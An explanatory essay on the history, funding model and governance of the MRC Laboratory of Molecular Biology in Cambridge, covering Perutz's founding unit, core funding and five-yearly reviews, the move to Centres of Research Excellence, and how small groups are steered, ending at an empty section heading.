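# The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology as a model research institute

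## How the laboratory grew out of a Cambridge physics department

The Medical Research Council Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) is a research institute in Cambridge, England, whose scientists study how living things work at the scale of single molecules. Most of its money comes from the Medical Research Council (MRC), the British public body for medical research, which is now part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). According to UKRI's *MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*, the institute concentrates on fundamental problems that call for several disciplines and long-term support. It opened under its present name in 1962. The laboratory's *Fast Facts* counts twelve Nobel prizes for work done there or in the small unit that preceded it, and people who plan research institutes have long wanted to know how it works.

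Before it had its current name, the institute began as two men in a physics department, working on a problem that nobody yet knew how to solve.

### Proteins under X-rays

Max Perutz, a chemist by training, came from Vienna to Cambridge in 1936 to take a doctorate. He had meant to work with the biochemist Frederick Gowland Hopkins, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Max Perutz (1914–2002)*, but he became a research student of J. D. Bernal instead. Bernal, who had discovered that protein crystals scatter X-rays into a regular pattern, ran a small crystallography group inside the Cavendish Laboratory, the university's physics department, then under Ernest Rutherford. Perutz's short memoir from the 1990s, *The Medical Research Council Laboratory of molecular biology*, is the best first-hand account of what followed. It is lively and generous to others, but it is a founder's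 view of his own success, written half a century after the start.

Perutz chose proteins because they seemed the central problem of biology. Chemists had recently shown that enzymes drive every chemical reaction in a living cell, and that all enzymes are proteins. Biologists wrongly believed that genes were proteins too. Yet almost nobody knew how a protein was built. Perutz settled on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, because it was easy to get and one of the few proteins that anyone had crystallised.

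Only X-ray crystallography could, in principle, reveal its structure. A crystal is a regular array of identical molecules. When a narrow beam of X-rays passes through it, the electrons in each molecule scatter the rays. Because the array repeats, the scattered waves cancel in most directions and reinforce one another in a few, which photographic film behind the crystal records as spots. Each spot corresponds to a regular ripple of electron density running through the crystal, and adding up all the ripples gives a map of where the atoms lie. To add them up, the crystallographer needs each ripple's height and its phase, meaning where its crests fall. The height can be worked out from the darkness of the spot, but the film does not record the phase.

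For a simple crystal such as common salt, a crystallographer could work around the missing phases by guessing an arrangement of atoms and checking it against the spots. Haemoglobin has thousands of atoms, so guessing was hopeless. Perutz began taking his X-ray pictures in 1937 but did not solve the phase problem until 1953. In the meantime he could establish only coarse features. The molecule was roughly a sphere with two identical halves, and its four haems (the iron-bearing groups that hold the oxygen) lay more or less parallel. Even this was new at a time when many scientists thought of proteins as shapeless colloids.

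The work was a gamble in the 1940s because it rested on a method that no one had yet used to solve a protein's structure, and the people using it could not say what would make it succeed. In 1950 Perutz and two colleagues published models of how protein chains fold that were wrong because none of the three knew that the bond linking one amino acid to the next is flat. Linus Pauling, an American chemist, did know this and got the fold right.

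Perutz eventually found that he could recover the missing phases by attaching a few heavy metal atoms to the protein without disturbing the rest of the crystal. Heavy atoms scatter X-rays strongly, so they make some spots darker and others fainter. The crystallographer can work out where the heavy atoms sit and use the changes in the spots to narrow down the phases. One kind of heavy atom usually leaves two possible phases for each spot, and a second kind, attached somewhere else, shows which is right.

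### A two-man unit, October 1947

Perutz could stay with the problem that long only because other people kept finding him money, most importantly Lawrence Bragg, who had founded X-ray analysis and took over the Cavendish after Rutherford's death in 1937. Bragg was not a biologist, but the idea of extending his method from salt to the molecules of the living cell fascinated him. When Germany annexed Austria and Perutz's own funds ran out, Bragg got him a grant from the American Rockefeller Foundation, which Perutz said saved his scientific career.

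The war interrupted the work when the British authorities interned Perutz as an enemy alien and sent him to Canada. They let him return in January 1941 and later put him to work on a scheme for floating airbases made of reinforced ice. John Kendrew, a chemist who had studied the speed of reactions before the war, joined him in 1945 (the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology has also given the date as 1946). Neither man had a secure post. The Rockefeller Foundation now thought that the university should pay Perutz's salary, but he waited nine years for the lectureship for which Bragg had recommended him. Kendrew had a two-year grant and no funding arranged after that. Their position would be familiar to anyone who depends on project grants, which are awarded competitively for a specific piece of research and usually last three to five years.

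David Keilin, a biologist who headed a nearby institute of parasitology, had lent Perutz and Kendrew bench space for growing their crystals. He was friendly with Sir Edward Mellanby, the head of the MRC, and suggested that Bragg apply to him for support. According to *Inside the Nobel Prize factory* (Connor, 2002), a newspaper report on the laboratory, Bragg and Mellanby agreed on this support over lunch at the Athenaeum, a London club. In October 1947 the MRC set up a unit to study the molecular structure of biological systems, with Perutz as its head and Kendrew as the only other founding member.

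When a physics professor asked a medical council for money, the request fitted work the council already supported. *Putting double helix in its place*, a Times Higher Education review of Soraya de Chadarevian's history of the laboratory, places the two-man unit within a wider MRC effort in biophysics, the study of living things with the methods of physics. In *Molecular biology as a force for peace*, an interview with EMBL, the European laboratory that Kendrew later led, de Chadarevian describes a period when research budgets grew and many scientists left their pre-war subjects for problems that seemed more meaningful. Biophysics also had a moral appeal after the atomic bomb, as a "physics of life". Her article *Reconstructing life. Molecular biology in postwar Britain* (2002) presents the laboratory as part of a new scientific culture that took shape after the war. If she is right, the unit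 owed its founding partly to timing, and a founder with the same idea in 1930 or 1970 would have dealt with a different MRC.

In 1947 the MRC supported two men and a line of work. The modern LMB relies on a larger version of this arrangement called core funding, in which an institute receives money as a whole for several years and divides it up itself. Connor describes how, in 2002, the MRC paid the whole budget as a block and the laboratory administered it centrally, so that all the scientists in effect shared equipment, stores and services. Core funding for the next five years depends on a five-yearly (quinquennial) review, in which outside scientists assess the institute. The two men faced no review as formal as this, and the MRC was patient with them through years when they had little to show.

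### What "molecular biology" came to mean

Perutz found the unit's official title cumbersome, and he and his colleagues later changed it to "Molecular Biology Unit". The new name reflected an ambition to explain what cells do, including how they pass on inherited characteristics, by finding the structure of the large molecules inside them, chiefly proteins and the nucleic acids DNA and RNA. The 1947 unit studied only one part of this, the shape of proteins.

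The unit's research widened as people arrived. Francis Crick, Hugh Huxley and James Watson were among the first, and Sydney Brenner came later from Johannesburg. Vernon Ingram came from London, and a series of visitors, including Seymour Benzer and Alexander Rich, came from the United States. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *History of the LMB*, the unit was soon working on DNA, muscle contraction and the structure of viruses. Watson and Crick proposed the double helix of DNA there in 1953, the same year that Perutz solved the phase problem. De Chadarevian writes in *Designs for Life* (2002) that the laboratory quickly became an "obligatory passage point" for the new science, a term from the sociology of science for a place that others in a field cannot easily avoid dealing with. In FEBS Network's *The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB)*, Hugh Pelham, the LMB's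 director from 2006 to 2018, called it the birthplace of molecular biology "at least in Europe".

By 1956 Perutz was spending his time begging for bench space for the unit, some of it in a butterfly museum and some in a room that had once housed a cyclotron. The unit's best-known home was a prefabricated hut in front of the Cavendish. Perutz dated the move there to 1956, while the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *The Hut* gives 1957. He thought of asking the MRC for a proper building but held back because nobody had yet solved a protein structure, the explanation of how DNA copies itself was still a plausible guess, and the unit was weak in biochemistry.

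### The merger of 1962

According to Perutz, three things changed in 1957. Kendrew used the heavy-atom method to produce a first, blurred structure of myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The American biologist Matthew Meselson showed that each new DNA double helix consists of one old strand and one new one, and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg showed that the new strand matches the old in the way Watson and Crick had predicted. Frederick Sanger, in the university's biochemistry department, agreed to join. He had just worked out the order of the amino acids in insulin, which no one had done for any protein before.

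Perutz sent the MRC a report on recent advances in molecular biology, together with plans for a laboratory. When he walked in to present them, one Council member told him it was the most interesting report he had ever read, and the Council approved the plans the same day. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's fiftieth-anniversary account, the official reason was the field's promise for medicine and related subjects.

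The building, beside the new Addenbrooke's Hospital on the southern edge of Cambridge, had 22,000 square feet (about 2,000 square metres) of floor space. The scientists moved in early in 1962, and the Queen opened it on 28 May. Perutz compared the joining of the research groups to a business merger. Sanger brought his group from biochemistry, and Perutz, Kendrew and Crick brought theirs from the Cavendish. Aaron Klug, who worked on the structure of viruses, came with his group from Birkbeck College in London. Hugh Huxley, who had been one of the unit's first members, returned alone from University College London.

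At the LMB, a group consists of a group leader, a scientist who chooses their own research problem, and the few people who work with them. Groups belong to divisions, the laboratory's few large departments. In 1962 there were three. Sanger led Protein and Nucleic Acid Chemistry, Crick and Brenner led Molecular Genetics, and Kendrew and Perutz led Structural Studies. The divisions followed the three sources of molecular biology: chemistry, the genetics of microbes, and crystallography.

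Perutz remembered about thirty scientists on the MRC's payroll at the start and roughly as many graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visitors. The laboratory's own figure is 43 scientists, all of whom had moved in by the middle of February. Perutz and the laboratory probably distinguished staff from guests differently. By the mid-1990s, according to Perutz, the MRC paid about a hundred scientists, other sources paid fifty, and there were a hundred students and visitors.

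The institute is now several times larger. In 2013 it moved to a building with about sixteen times the floor area of the first and room for about 440 scientists and 160 support staff. The laboratory's *Science*, a page from late 2026, lists 54 group leaders, with 12 to 16 in each of four divisions: Structural Studies, Protein and Nucleic Acid Chemistry, Cell Biology (the successor to Molecular Genetics) and Neurobiology, which was added later. Most groups have remained small, with four to eight people besides the leader, according to the laboratory's *Research Groups*. Jan Löwe, a structural biologist who came as a postdoctoral researcher in 1996, has been director since 2018, as the laboratory's *Leadership* records.

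### "Grown haphazardly"

In the late 1950s, when the unit still worked in its hut, a Soviet delegation came to see the "Institute of Molecular Biology" and asked Perutz how he had planned it. They imagined that he had recruited two people from each science and set them to find the atomic structure of living matter. They were disappointed when he told them that the unit "had grown haphazardly" and that he let people do whatever interested them.

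Perutz tells this story partly to make fun of planners, so it needs some care. The chronology supports him for the years from 1936 to 1957. The unit owed its existence to Bragg's curiosity, a foreign charity and Keilin's friendship with Mellanby, and Crick and Watson's work on DNA was not part of the MRC's purpose in founding it. The laboratory of 1962 was more deliberate. Perutz wrote a case for it and drew up plans. He knew which discipline he lacked, and Sanger supplied it by agreeing to come. Perutz also thought hard about what to put in the building and how to govern the laboratory.

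Sanger already had a Nobel prize when he moved into the new laboratory in 1962. Watson, Crick, Kendrew and Perutz received theirs within months of its opening, for work they had done in the unit. Some of the laboratory's later habits, including building its own instruments, dated from the Cavendish years, but the purpose-built laboratory and its governing board came after those discoveries and cannot have caused them. This matters to anyone who wants to copy the laboratory, because any contribution from the 1962 organisation can appear only in later work.

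## Core funding and the five-yearly review

In his 2013 essay *Building for the future*, Pelham wrote that core funding was perhaps the most important difference between the LMB and a university department. He put the MRC's share of the laboratory's funding at over 80 per cent, and the core funding for 2012 to 2017 at almost £170 million.

### Dividing £170 million

Spread evenly, that is about £34 million a year. If it made up four-fifths of the laboratory's income, other funders together contributed at most about £8.5 million a year. Divided among the 54 groups the laboratory lists today, the £34 million comes to roughly £630,000 per group a year. That figure gives only a sense of scale, because it divides 2012 money by the 2026 number of groups, and the money also has to pay for the stores, shared instruments and support staff.

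No group has a rigid budget of its own. The director and the heads of the four divisions make the strategic choices and can move money during the five years as the work requires. The MRC pays for a strategy that it has agreed with the laboratory, so it has a say in the broad directions, but the laboratory decides what happens within them. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *LMB has been awarded £49m to study the human brain* (2012), £49 million of the £170 million was for the biology of the brain, and the award also covered a new centre for chemical and synthetic biology.

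Core funding differs most clearly from a project grant when an idea fails. A scientist who decides two years into a project grant that the idea was wrong is in an awkward position, because the grant pays for that idea and often for the people testing it. At the LMB, funding is not tied to a project. Most of the equipment is shared, so a group can use the same instruments to work on something else, and the division head can raise or lower the group's funding to suit the next idea.

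Pelham gives an example of how a division head might use this position. When the LMB was considering the protein engineer Greg Winter for a permanent post in the 1980s, Sanger, who led the division, suggested that he would fit in better if he applied his new methods to antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise invaders, rather than to enzymes. This was only a suggestion, but it presumably carried some weight while Winter's post was undecided. Winter went on to "humanise" mouse antibodies, replacing most of the mouse protein with human protein so that patients' immune systems would tolerate them, and this turned antibodies into a major class of drugs.

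Pelham also believed that a shared budget makes people generous, because the next award depends on the whole laboratory's performance and everyone gains when a colleague does well. A weak group could coast on its neighbours' results, and Pelham relied on peer pressure to prevent that. As a young group leader, he had most wanted the formidable people around him to take him seriously. These are a director's impressions of his own laboratory, and he had no similar laboratory without a shared budget to compare it with.

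The core funding does not include buildings and some large equipment. The building that opened in 2013 cost £212 million, more than the whole five-year award. The government gave the MRC £67 million towards it, according to Fierce Biotech's *Work on laboratory of the future to begin in Cambridge* (2008). UKRI's *Investment in World Class Labs to maintain UK infrastructure* lists the LMB among the recipients of a later round of extra equipment funding.

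### Eighteen months of inspection

The MRC has long reviewed both the LMB and its university units every five years. Dr W. J. Astle, who works in one of the university units and is an officer of the local lecturers' union, described the process in a university debate in June 2024, published in the university's official journal, the Cambridge University Reporter. He said each review took eighteen months, nearly a third of the period it governed. Outside scientists assessed the unit's publications and plans, and an expert panel inspected the site. Some reviews led to the closure of a research group, usually one principal investigator and a few staff, and occasionally of a whole unit.

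Generally, though, a unit survived as long as its science remained exceptional. Astle calculated that, at the previous decade's rate of closures, a unit would last about thirty years on average. So in practice five-year funding worked like a much longer commitment with a regular risk of closure.

The LMB's five-yearly review can cover much more than its research. According to *Minutes of the Council business meeting* (Pavlov, 2022), a report prepared for the 2021 review found too few women at certain career stages. The next summer Löwe, the director, presented the MRC's Council with a plan to correct this. He said the LMB struggled to recruit and keep senior women because comparable institutes offered better pay and conditions. Long-term funding had evidently not made the LMB's salaries competitive. The Council praised the plan but wanted the laboratory to be more ambitious about its executive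 committee.

### One man to persuade

Perutz dealt mostly with Harold Himsworth, the MRC's secretary (its chief executive) from 1949 to 1968, who negotiated the council's annual grant directly with the Treasury. Himsworth could then take decisions himself within the Council's broad policy, and Perutz reported to him rather than to a committee. By Perutz's account, Himsworth's staff thought their main job was to help the scientists do their research. Himsworth kept supporting the unit when there was only the faintest hope that its work would benefit medicine.

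Perutz thought that the governments of Margaret Thatcher, prime minister from 1979 to 1990, had destroyed much of this. He complained that directors now faced so much paperwork in the name of "accountability" that it kept them from the science for which they had won their posts. A ministerial committee had also come between the MRC and the Treasury, dividing the science budget among the research councils. Today the MRC's share comes through UKRI, which adds another layer.

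He admitted, however, that none of this had "so far affected the amazing productivity" of the laboratory. That weakens his complaint, although discoveries in the mid-1990s might have owed something to decisions made under the old system. Himsworth's way of working also carried a risk that Perutz, who had benefited from it, had little reason to dwell on. A secretary with the same authority and less patience could have closed the unit in 1952, when it had published a wrong model of how protein chains fold and had not yet solved a protein's structure.

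### Two projects that took decades

Perutz began work on haemoglobin in 1937 and solved the phase problem in 1953. His work produced a first, blurred map of the molecule in 1959, after twenty-two years, and a structure detailed enough to place individual atoms in 1968, after thirty-one.

The MRC paid for only part of this work, although it is the most famous example of long-term public funding. MRC support began ten years into the project, and the American Rockefeller Foundation's grant, which Perutz called crucial to the unit's success, continued until the mid-1960s. The foundation also bought the unit its precision cameras.

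Brenner's work on a worm is a clearer example, because it began inside the LMB and stayed there. In June 1963 he wrote to Perutz that the classical problems of molecular biology would soon be solved and that he wanted to move on to development and the nervous system. For this he needed an animal simple enough to understand completely. He chose *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long that lives in soil, eats bacteria and produces a new generation in a few days.

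Brenner treated worms with a chemical that causes mutations and picked out descendants that moved oddly or had the wrong shape. Breeding these mutants with one another showed him which faults came from the same gene and where on the chromosomes that gene lay. His main paper on this, *The Genetics of Caenorhabditis elegans*, appeared in 1974, eleven years after his letter.

Meanwhile, colleagues were working out how the nerve cells connect. They cut worms into extremely thin slices, photographed the slices in an electron microscope and traced each nerve fibre from one picture to the next, largely by hand. In 1986, twenty-three years after the proposal, John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Brenner published *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. It described all 302 nerve cells of the adult hermaphrodite and the connections among them, which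 nobody had done before for any animal.

A series of three-year grants would probably not have paid for either project. Perutz made the same claim about Richard Henderson's atomic model of bacteriorhodopsin, a protein that captures light in certain microbes, and about two other long efforts at the LMB. But all of these projects succeeded. A fair test would also include the twenty-year projects that failed and what they cost, which founders seldom discuss at length in their memoirs.

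### What the antibodies earned

The best-known drug to come from Winter's antibody work is Humira, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. The journalist Anna Fazackerley reported that in 2005 the American company Abbott agreed to pay $255 million (£144 million) in place of future royalties on it. The MRC's share was $191 million, and according to LifeArc's *MRC to receive over USD200m*, Abbott would pay the MRC a further $7.5 million over five years if the drug stayed on the market.

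The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Technology Transfer* puts total income from royalties, share sales and licences at over £700 million, and adds that antibody income was falling as patents expired. A more recent page, the laboratory's *Commercial Activities*, gives £1 billion. That would pay for about twenty-nine years of core funding at the 2012 to 2017 rate. The comparison slightly favours the laboratory, because it adds up decades of income without adjusting for inflation and leaves out the costs of earning it.

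This income does not make the LMB independent. Fazackerley wrote that the Humira money would go into the MRC's overall funding, so the laboratory could not fund itself from its patents. Antibodies are also a single very large success, so their income is a poor guide to what a typical long project earns.

### Howard Hughes investigators and their rivals

The best outside evidence on this kind of funding comes from the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, employs selected biologists while they stay at their own universities. It appoints them for several years at a time, judges their work as a whole and lets them change direction. If it does not renew an appointment, it gives the scientist reduced support for a period to find other money. Most of these biologists' university colleagues depend on project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the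 American government's medical research funder.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared the two in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They followed 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995, and just under 400 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and worked on NIH grants. Hughes picks people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would mostly have reflected its choice of scientists rather than the effect of its funding. They therefore gave extra weight to the prize winners who had most resembled the Hughes scientists beforehand, on characteristics such as field, career stage and publication record. They then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

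On the preferred estimate, the Hughes scientists published 39 per cent more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96 per cent more papers among the most-cited 1 per cent. They also moved into topics that were newer to them.

Hughes scientists also published 35 per cent more flops, which the economists defined as papers that were cited less, allowing for their age, than the author's least-cited paper from before the appointment. The economists took this as a sign that the scientists were taking bigger risks, since someone who was simply getting better should have had fewer flops. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because if total output rose by 39 per cent, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The increase in very large successes is more striking.

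The study's weak point is its matching, which can balance the two groups only on what the economists could measure. The Hughes panel also had expert judgements of where each scientist's work was heading. If the panel was good at spotting people on the verge of a breakthrough, some of the 96 per cent is a selection effect. Hughes scientists also received more money and more prestige, and prestige attracts good students. The study cannot separate the effects of money and prestige from that of the longer horizon.

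It also tests only part of the LMB's arrangement. The Hughes scientists were individuals at universities across the United States, so the results support funding people for several years and tolerating their failures. They do not show whether it helps for fifty groups in one institute to share a budget.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tried to isolate the effect of funding length. They surveyed American academics, offering them imaginary grants of randomly varied size and duration and asking how each would change their research. Longer grants made respondents more willing to take on risky projects, but only if they already had tenure, which suggests that long-term funding and a secure job work best together. Even for tenured academics, the effects were small. Respondents also much preferred more money to more time. People may behave differently with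 real grants.

Myers and Tham concluded that the terms of a grant matter more for their effect on who applies than for their effect on those who get it. Something similar may be true of the LMB. Pelham wrote that Venki Ramakrishnan moved there from the United States because he wanted long-term support to work out the structure of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in cells. He already had this goal, and the funding persuaded him to pursue it in Cambridge.

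### The university units lose their core funding

Until recently the MRC also supported about twenty research units in British universities with core funding and five-yearly reviews, which makes them a natural comparison for the LMB. In July 2022 it announced that it would stop. UKRI's *MRC to change approach to unit and centre funding* set out a new model in which universities compete for grants of up to £3 million a year over fourteen years. The MRC later named the new bodies Centres of Research Excellence.

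The funding lasts longer than core funding on paper, and its terms differ in nearly every other respect. UKRI's *MRC Centre of Research Excellence*, the call for the fourth round of applications, allows at most £21 million for the first seven years, with a review in year six to release funding for the second seven. The LMB received more than that in a single year. The grant normally pays for 15 to 30 per cent of the lead scientists' time. The centre must at least double its budget from outside sources by year seven and pursue a defined challenge with objectives it can reach in fourteen years, "not through open ended discovery research programmes".

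If the MRC had founded Perutz and Kendrew's unit on these terms in October 1947, the year-six review would have fallen in 1953, the year of the double helix and of Perutz's heavy-atom method. The fourteen years would have ended in 1961, two years after the first map of haemoglobin, so the unit would have had just enough time. The other conditions would have been harder to meet, because Perutz and Kendrew had no secure posts and would have had to find most of their salaries elsewhere, and DNA lay outside the challenge they had proposed.

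Brenner's worm project would have done worse. Its review would have come in 1969, five years before the main genetics paper, and its funding would have ended nine years before the wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system was published.

Directors of existing units objected as soon as the details were known. In Times Higher Education's *Scientists fear funding threat to ‘stellar’ MRC research units* (2023), senior scientists warned that core budgets could fall by up to 70 per cent, since some units had been receiving about £10 million a year. Wendy Bickmore, whose Human Genetics Unit in Edinburgh had won £53 million for five years in 2018, argued that discoveries need scale and sustained money, and that Britain needed more large institutes like the LMB. Technicians and other support staff were a particular worry because, as Astle pointed out, the new grants would pay for them only where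 they directly served the centre's research, leaving the universities to cover the rest.

One reason for the change was a review the MRC published in 2020, which praised the units but found that they could respond faster to new problems and work more with other funders. Lord Vallance (2024), the science minister, defended the new model in a letter to Lord Winston, who had raised the matter in Parliament. Vallance wrote that turnover among the centres would free money for new challenges, and that a seven-year cycle with a lighter review would leave scientists more time for research.

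The point about turnover is the strongest, and the LMB's own history supports it. In 1947 Perutz and Kendrew were newcomers asking for money, and a council that had committed all its money to existing units could not have helped them. Vallance's point about time is harder to accept, because a scientist who must raise most of a salary from other grants will probably spend more time applying for money, even if the centre's own review is lighter.

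By late 2025 the MRC itself had little evidence of whether its Centres of Research Excellence were meeting their aims. The Council asked for proof that they were, but accepted that it might take two or three years to appear (Bryan and Vellender, 2026, *Minutes of the MRC Council Business Meeting*). The first two rounds had produced five centres, according to UKRI's *MRC Centres of Research Excellence*.

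The effect on jobs came sooner. Cambridge University had six of the units, with more than 550 staff, and its governing Council said it could not absorb the cost. The Epidemiology Unit applied unsuccessfully to become a centre. In April 2026 it became part of a university institute, with 29 redundancies and other departures, according to the Board of Scrutiny, the university's internal watchdog. The Board also heard of serious faults in the process, including doubts about whether the consultation with staff had met legal requirements. *Cambridge University and the MRC Units* (2026), an article by the 21 Group, a campaign group, quotes the Board and claims the university was repeating the same mistakes at the Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit.

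That unit's MRC funding was due to end in 2027. In December 2026, Times Higher Education's *Cambridge ‘mishandling’ job losses after MRC funding changes* reported that the university was making leading scientists there redundant and that the leaders of three internationally known neuroscience programmes were leaving. The scientists accused the university of mishandling the process. EdexLive's *University of Cambridge opens new institute for brain health research* reports that a new Cambridge Mind and Brain Institute, due to open in April 2027, will build on the unit's work.

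The MRC's decision and the university's finances both contributed to these losses, and it is difficult to say how much each is to blame. It is too early to tell from the losses whether the new centres will do better or worse science, but they do show how much a research group's survival can depend on who pays salaries between grants.

### The LMB under UKRI's new budget

The change covered units and centres in universities, which did not include the LMB. The MRC Laboratory of Medical Sciences (2024), in London, describes itself and the LMB as the MRC's two physical institutes. The LMB has no host university to take over its staff, and it still recruits through UKRI. It therefore kept its core funding while the units lost theirs.

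UKRI has reorganised its whole budget. Ian Chapman, its chief executive, told the MRC's Council in December 2025 that half of the money would go to curiosity-driven research, a quarter to the priorities of government and society, and a quarter to helping innovative companies grow. Most of the LMB's work seems to belong in the curiosity-driven half. The Council advised the MRC to protect stability and funding for research that scientists propose themselves, but also to decide which investments it could give up and how its institutes could best serve its priorities. Bryan and Vellender's minutes do not mention the LMB by name.

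In February 2026, Chapman said in an open letter reported by Times Higher Education that room for new curiosity-driven research awards would increase as old commitments ended, although he also warned of further cuts elsewhere. UKRI has continued to make five-year awards to institutes. In September 2026 it gave two other institutes, the Rosalind Franklin Institute and the Henry Royce Institute, just over £160 million between them, according to WebWire's *£162 million boost for vital UK life sciences and materials research*.

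If the LMB has kept to the five-year cycle that Pelham described, its current funding period ends in 2027. UKRI expects to finish its reorganisation by the start of the 2027–28 financial year, so the LMB's next award would be among the first under the new system. In autumn 2026 the LMB was advertising for two new group leaders, and its *Curious about how life works?* still promised them long-term support and core-funded facilities.

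## The governing board and the small groups

The LMB received core funding and divided the money itself. From 1962, a committee of four of its scientists, all of whom also did their own research, decided who got posts, space and equipment.

### A chairman instead of a director

Perutz had been director of the old unit since 1947, according to The Independent's obituary, *Max Perutz*. When the unit became the LMB, he persuaded the MRC to make him chairman of a Governing Board rather than director. The other members were Crick, Kendrew and Sanger. The Board took the major decisions on scientific policy, and Perutz carried them out and answered to the MRC for the money.

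Perutz explained that the four, all in their forties, did not differ in age or distinction. Sanger already had a Nobel prize, so it would have been awkward for Perutz to become his boss. Physics Today's *In praise of egalitarianism* (2013), which draws on a commentary by the historian of medicine William Bynum, gives a more practical reason. A director would have had to give up his experiments when he stepped down, and Perutz did not want to.

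The Board met rarely and, by Perutz's account, never directed the laboratory's research. It tried to attract or keep talented young people and gave them a free hand. His own job was to take an interest in their work and make sure they had the means to do it. This left him time for his own work on haemoglobin, and he finished solving its atomic structure six years into his chairmanship. He thought that seeing the chairman at the bench or the X-ray tube was good for morale.

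The Board rarely needed to meet, partly because its members led the divisions. Sanger could presumably settle most everyday questions about a chemist's post or bench space. Brenner, who led Molecular Genetics jointly with Crick, had no seat at first, but a photograph from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology shows that he and Hugh Huxley had joined by 1967.

Perutz says that this worked smoothly and mentions no fight over policy, but a chairman writing about his friends thirty years later might well have left one out. A board of equals has no obvious way to settle a serious quarrel, and some of its members had strong opinions. Crick and Brenner, for example, stayed away when the Queen opened the building because they disapproved of royalty. Giving each strong personality a division to run probably helped prevent quarrels, and so did Perutz's temperament. Another obituary, *Max Perutz*,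 credits him with "irresistible powers of gentle persuasion".

### Audrey Martin's office, and what replaced it

Until 1973 the laboratory had only one administrator, Audrey Martin. It was still small, its scientists had few grants to administer, and the MRC asked for little paperwork.

The office has since grown into a department. A chief operating officer, who arrived in 2015, now runs teams for finance, personnel, research contracts, IT, purchasing, and health and safety, among others, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology. The laboratory is several times larger than it was and needs more administrators, and some of these teams do work that hardly existed in 1962. The paperwork Perutz complained about therefore increased both because the laboratory grew and because outside demands on it grew, but in his memoir he blames only the outside demands.

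The title of director returned in 1979, when Brenner succeeded Perutz, and every later head of the laboratory has used it. An Executive Committee chaired by the director replaced the Governing Board. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, each of the last three directors (Richard Henderson, Pelham and Löwe) was deputy director first. A new director therefore already knows how the laboratory works, but is less likely to have seen a different arrangement work better.

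### Inside a small group

Some earlier LMB groups were even smaller than today's. Greg Winter's autobiographical essay, *Sir Gregory P. Winter*, describes two of them. In the late 1970s George Brownlee set out to sequence the genes of the influenza virus with Winter and one doctoral student, Stan Fields. When Winter later began to redesign antibodies, he had one research officer, Peter Jones. Groups this small could take on ambitious problems because they could get help from their neighbours. Brownlee's group worked closely with Sanger's, which had invented the sequencing method, and another colleague gave Winter the DNA he needed to make cells produce his antibodies.

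Pelham explains that group leaders choose their own problems because the best scientists are best placed to see the opportunities, so a laboratory should hire them and let them decide. According to the Cambridge obituary of Perutz, his staff felt free to choose their own direction, but he gave them a picture of where the work should lead in the long run. This suggests that he guided them rather more than he admitted.

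Young scientists could also get credit for their work. The 1953 paper on the double helix lists only Watson, a visitor aged 25, and Crick, who had not finished his doctorate. It does not list Perutz, who headed the unit, or Bragg, who headed the department. In 1975 Georges Köhler, a postdoctoral visitor, and César Milstein, his senior colleague, described how to grow cells that make unlimited amounts of a single antibody. Köhler's name comes first, and he and Milstein later shared a Nobel prize. These papers are famous, however, and a count of author lists on the laboratory's ordinary papers would be better evidence.

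Winter's career also shows what could happen to people when a project or group ended. In 1975 his doctoral supervisor, Brian Hartley, became a professor in London, and Winter had to follow him there before finishing his thesis. When Brownlee left for a chair at Oxford a few years later, the LMB let Winter and Fields stay until they had completed the influenza sequence. A fellowship from Trinity College, Cambridge, paid Winter's salary until it ran out in 1981, when Sanger offered him a short-term MRC post to try out his ideas about proteins.

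This was informal and quick, but it depended on the division head having a post to give and thinking well of the person who needed it, so a scientist the head had overlooked would have fared less well.

### Who pointed Greg Winter towards antibodies?

Pelham says that Sanger suggested Winter's switch from enzymes to antibodies. Winter remembers that Milstein, an expert on antibodies, agreed to his tenure (a permanent post) and suggested the change. Milstein took over the division when Sanger retired in October 1983. Winter is very probably right, because Pelham dates the episode to the mid-1980s, after Sanger had retired.

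The confusion may have come from an earlier case. Milstein recalled in *César Milstein*, an autobiographical note, that he moved from enzymes to immunology at Sanger's suggestion, after political persecution in Argentina brought him back to Cambridge in the 1960s. Twenty years later, Milstein steered Winter toward immunology.

Winter had been changing chosen amino acids in an enzyme, by altering its gene, to learn what each one did. In January 1984 an attacker dislocated his shoulder and left his right arm temporarily paralysed. Unable to work at the bench, he studied protein structures on the laboratory's computer graphics system and, with Milstein's suggestion in mind, looked closely at antibodies. An antibody binds its target with a few loops at its tips. Winter saw that he might be able to move the loops of a mouse antibody onto a human one, which would then bind the same target.

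Milstein gave Greg Winter the post that Jones filled. Eighteen months' work produced a humanised antibody that bound its target about as tightly as the mouse original. Another humanised antibody, made with a group in the university's pathology department, soon cleared a large mass of tumour from the spleens of two patients with lymphoma.

Perutz could truthfully say that the Board never directed research, because division heads steered it through their control of tenure and posts. People probably still tell the stories of the suggestions to Milstein and Winter because both led to Nobel prizes, and suggestions that led nowhere would be easier to forget.

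The laboratory also uses its equipment budget to steer research. Chander Velu, a management scholar at Cambridge, and two colleagues interviewed senior scientists inside and outside the LMB and read its management records. IfM's *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs*, a summary from Velu's own institute, reports that groups make their own decisions about scientific resources, while the Executive Committee decides on major technology. The committee favours overlapping requests from several groups, which gives group leaders a reason to look for common interests. The study describes the management well, but it is weaker evidence that the management caused the discoveries, because it does not compare the LMB with a similar laboratory run differently.

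### When a problem outgrew the group

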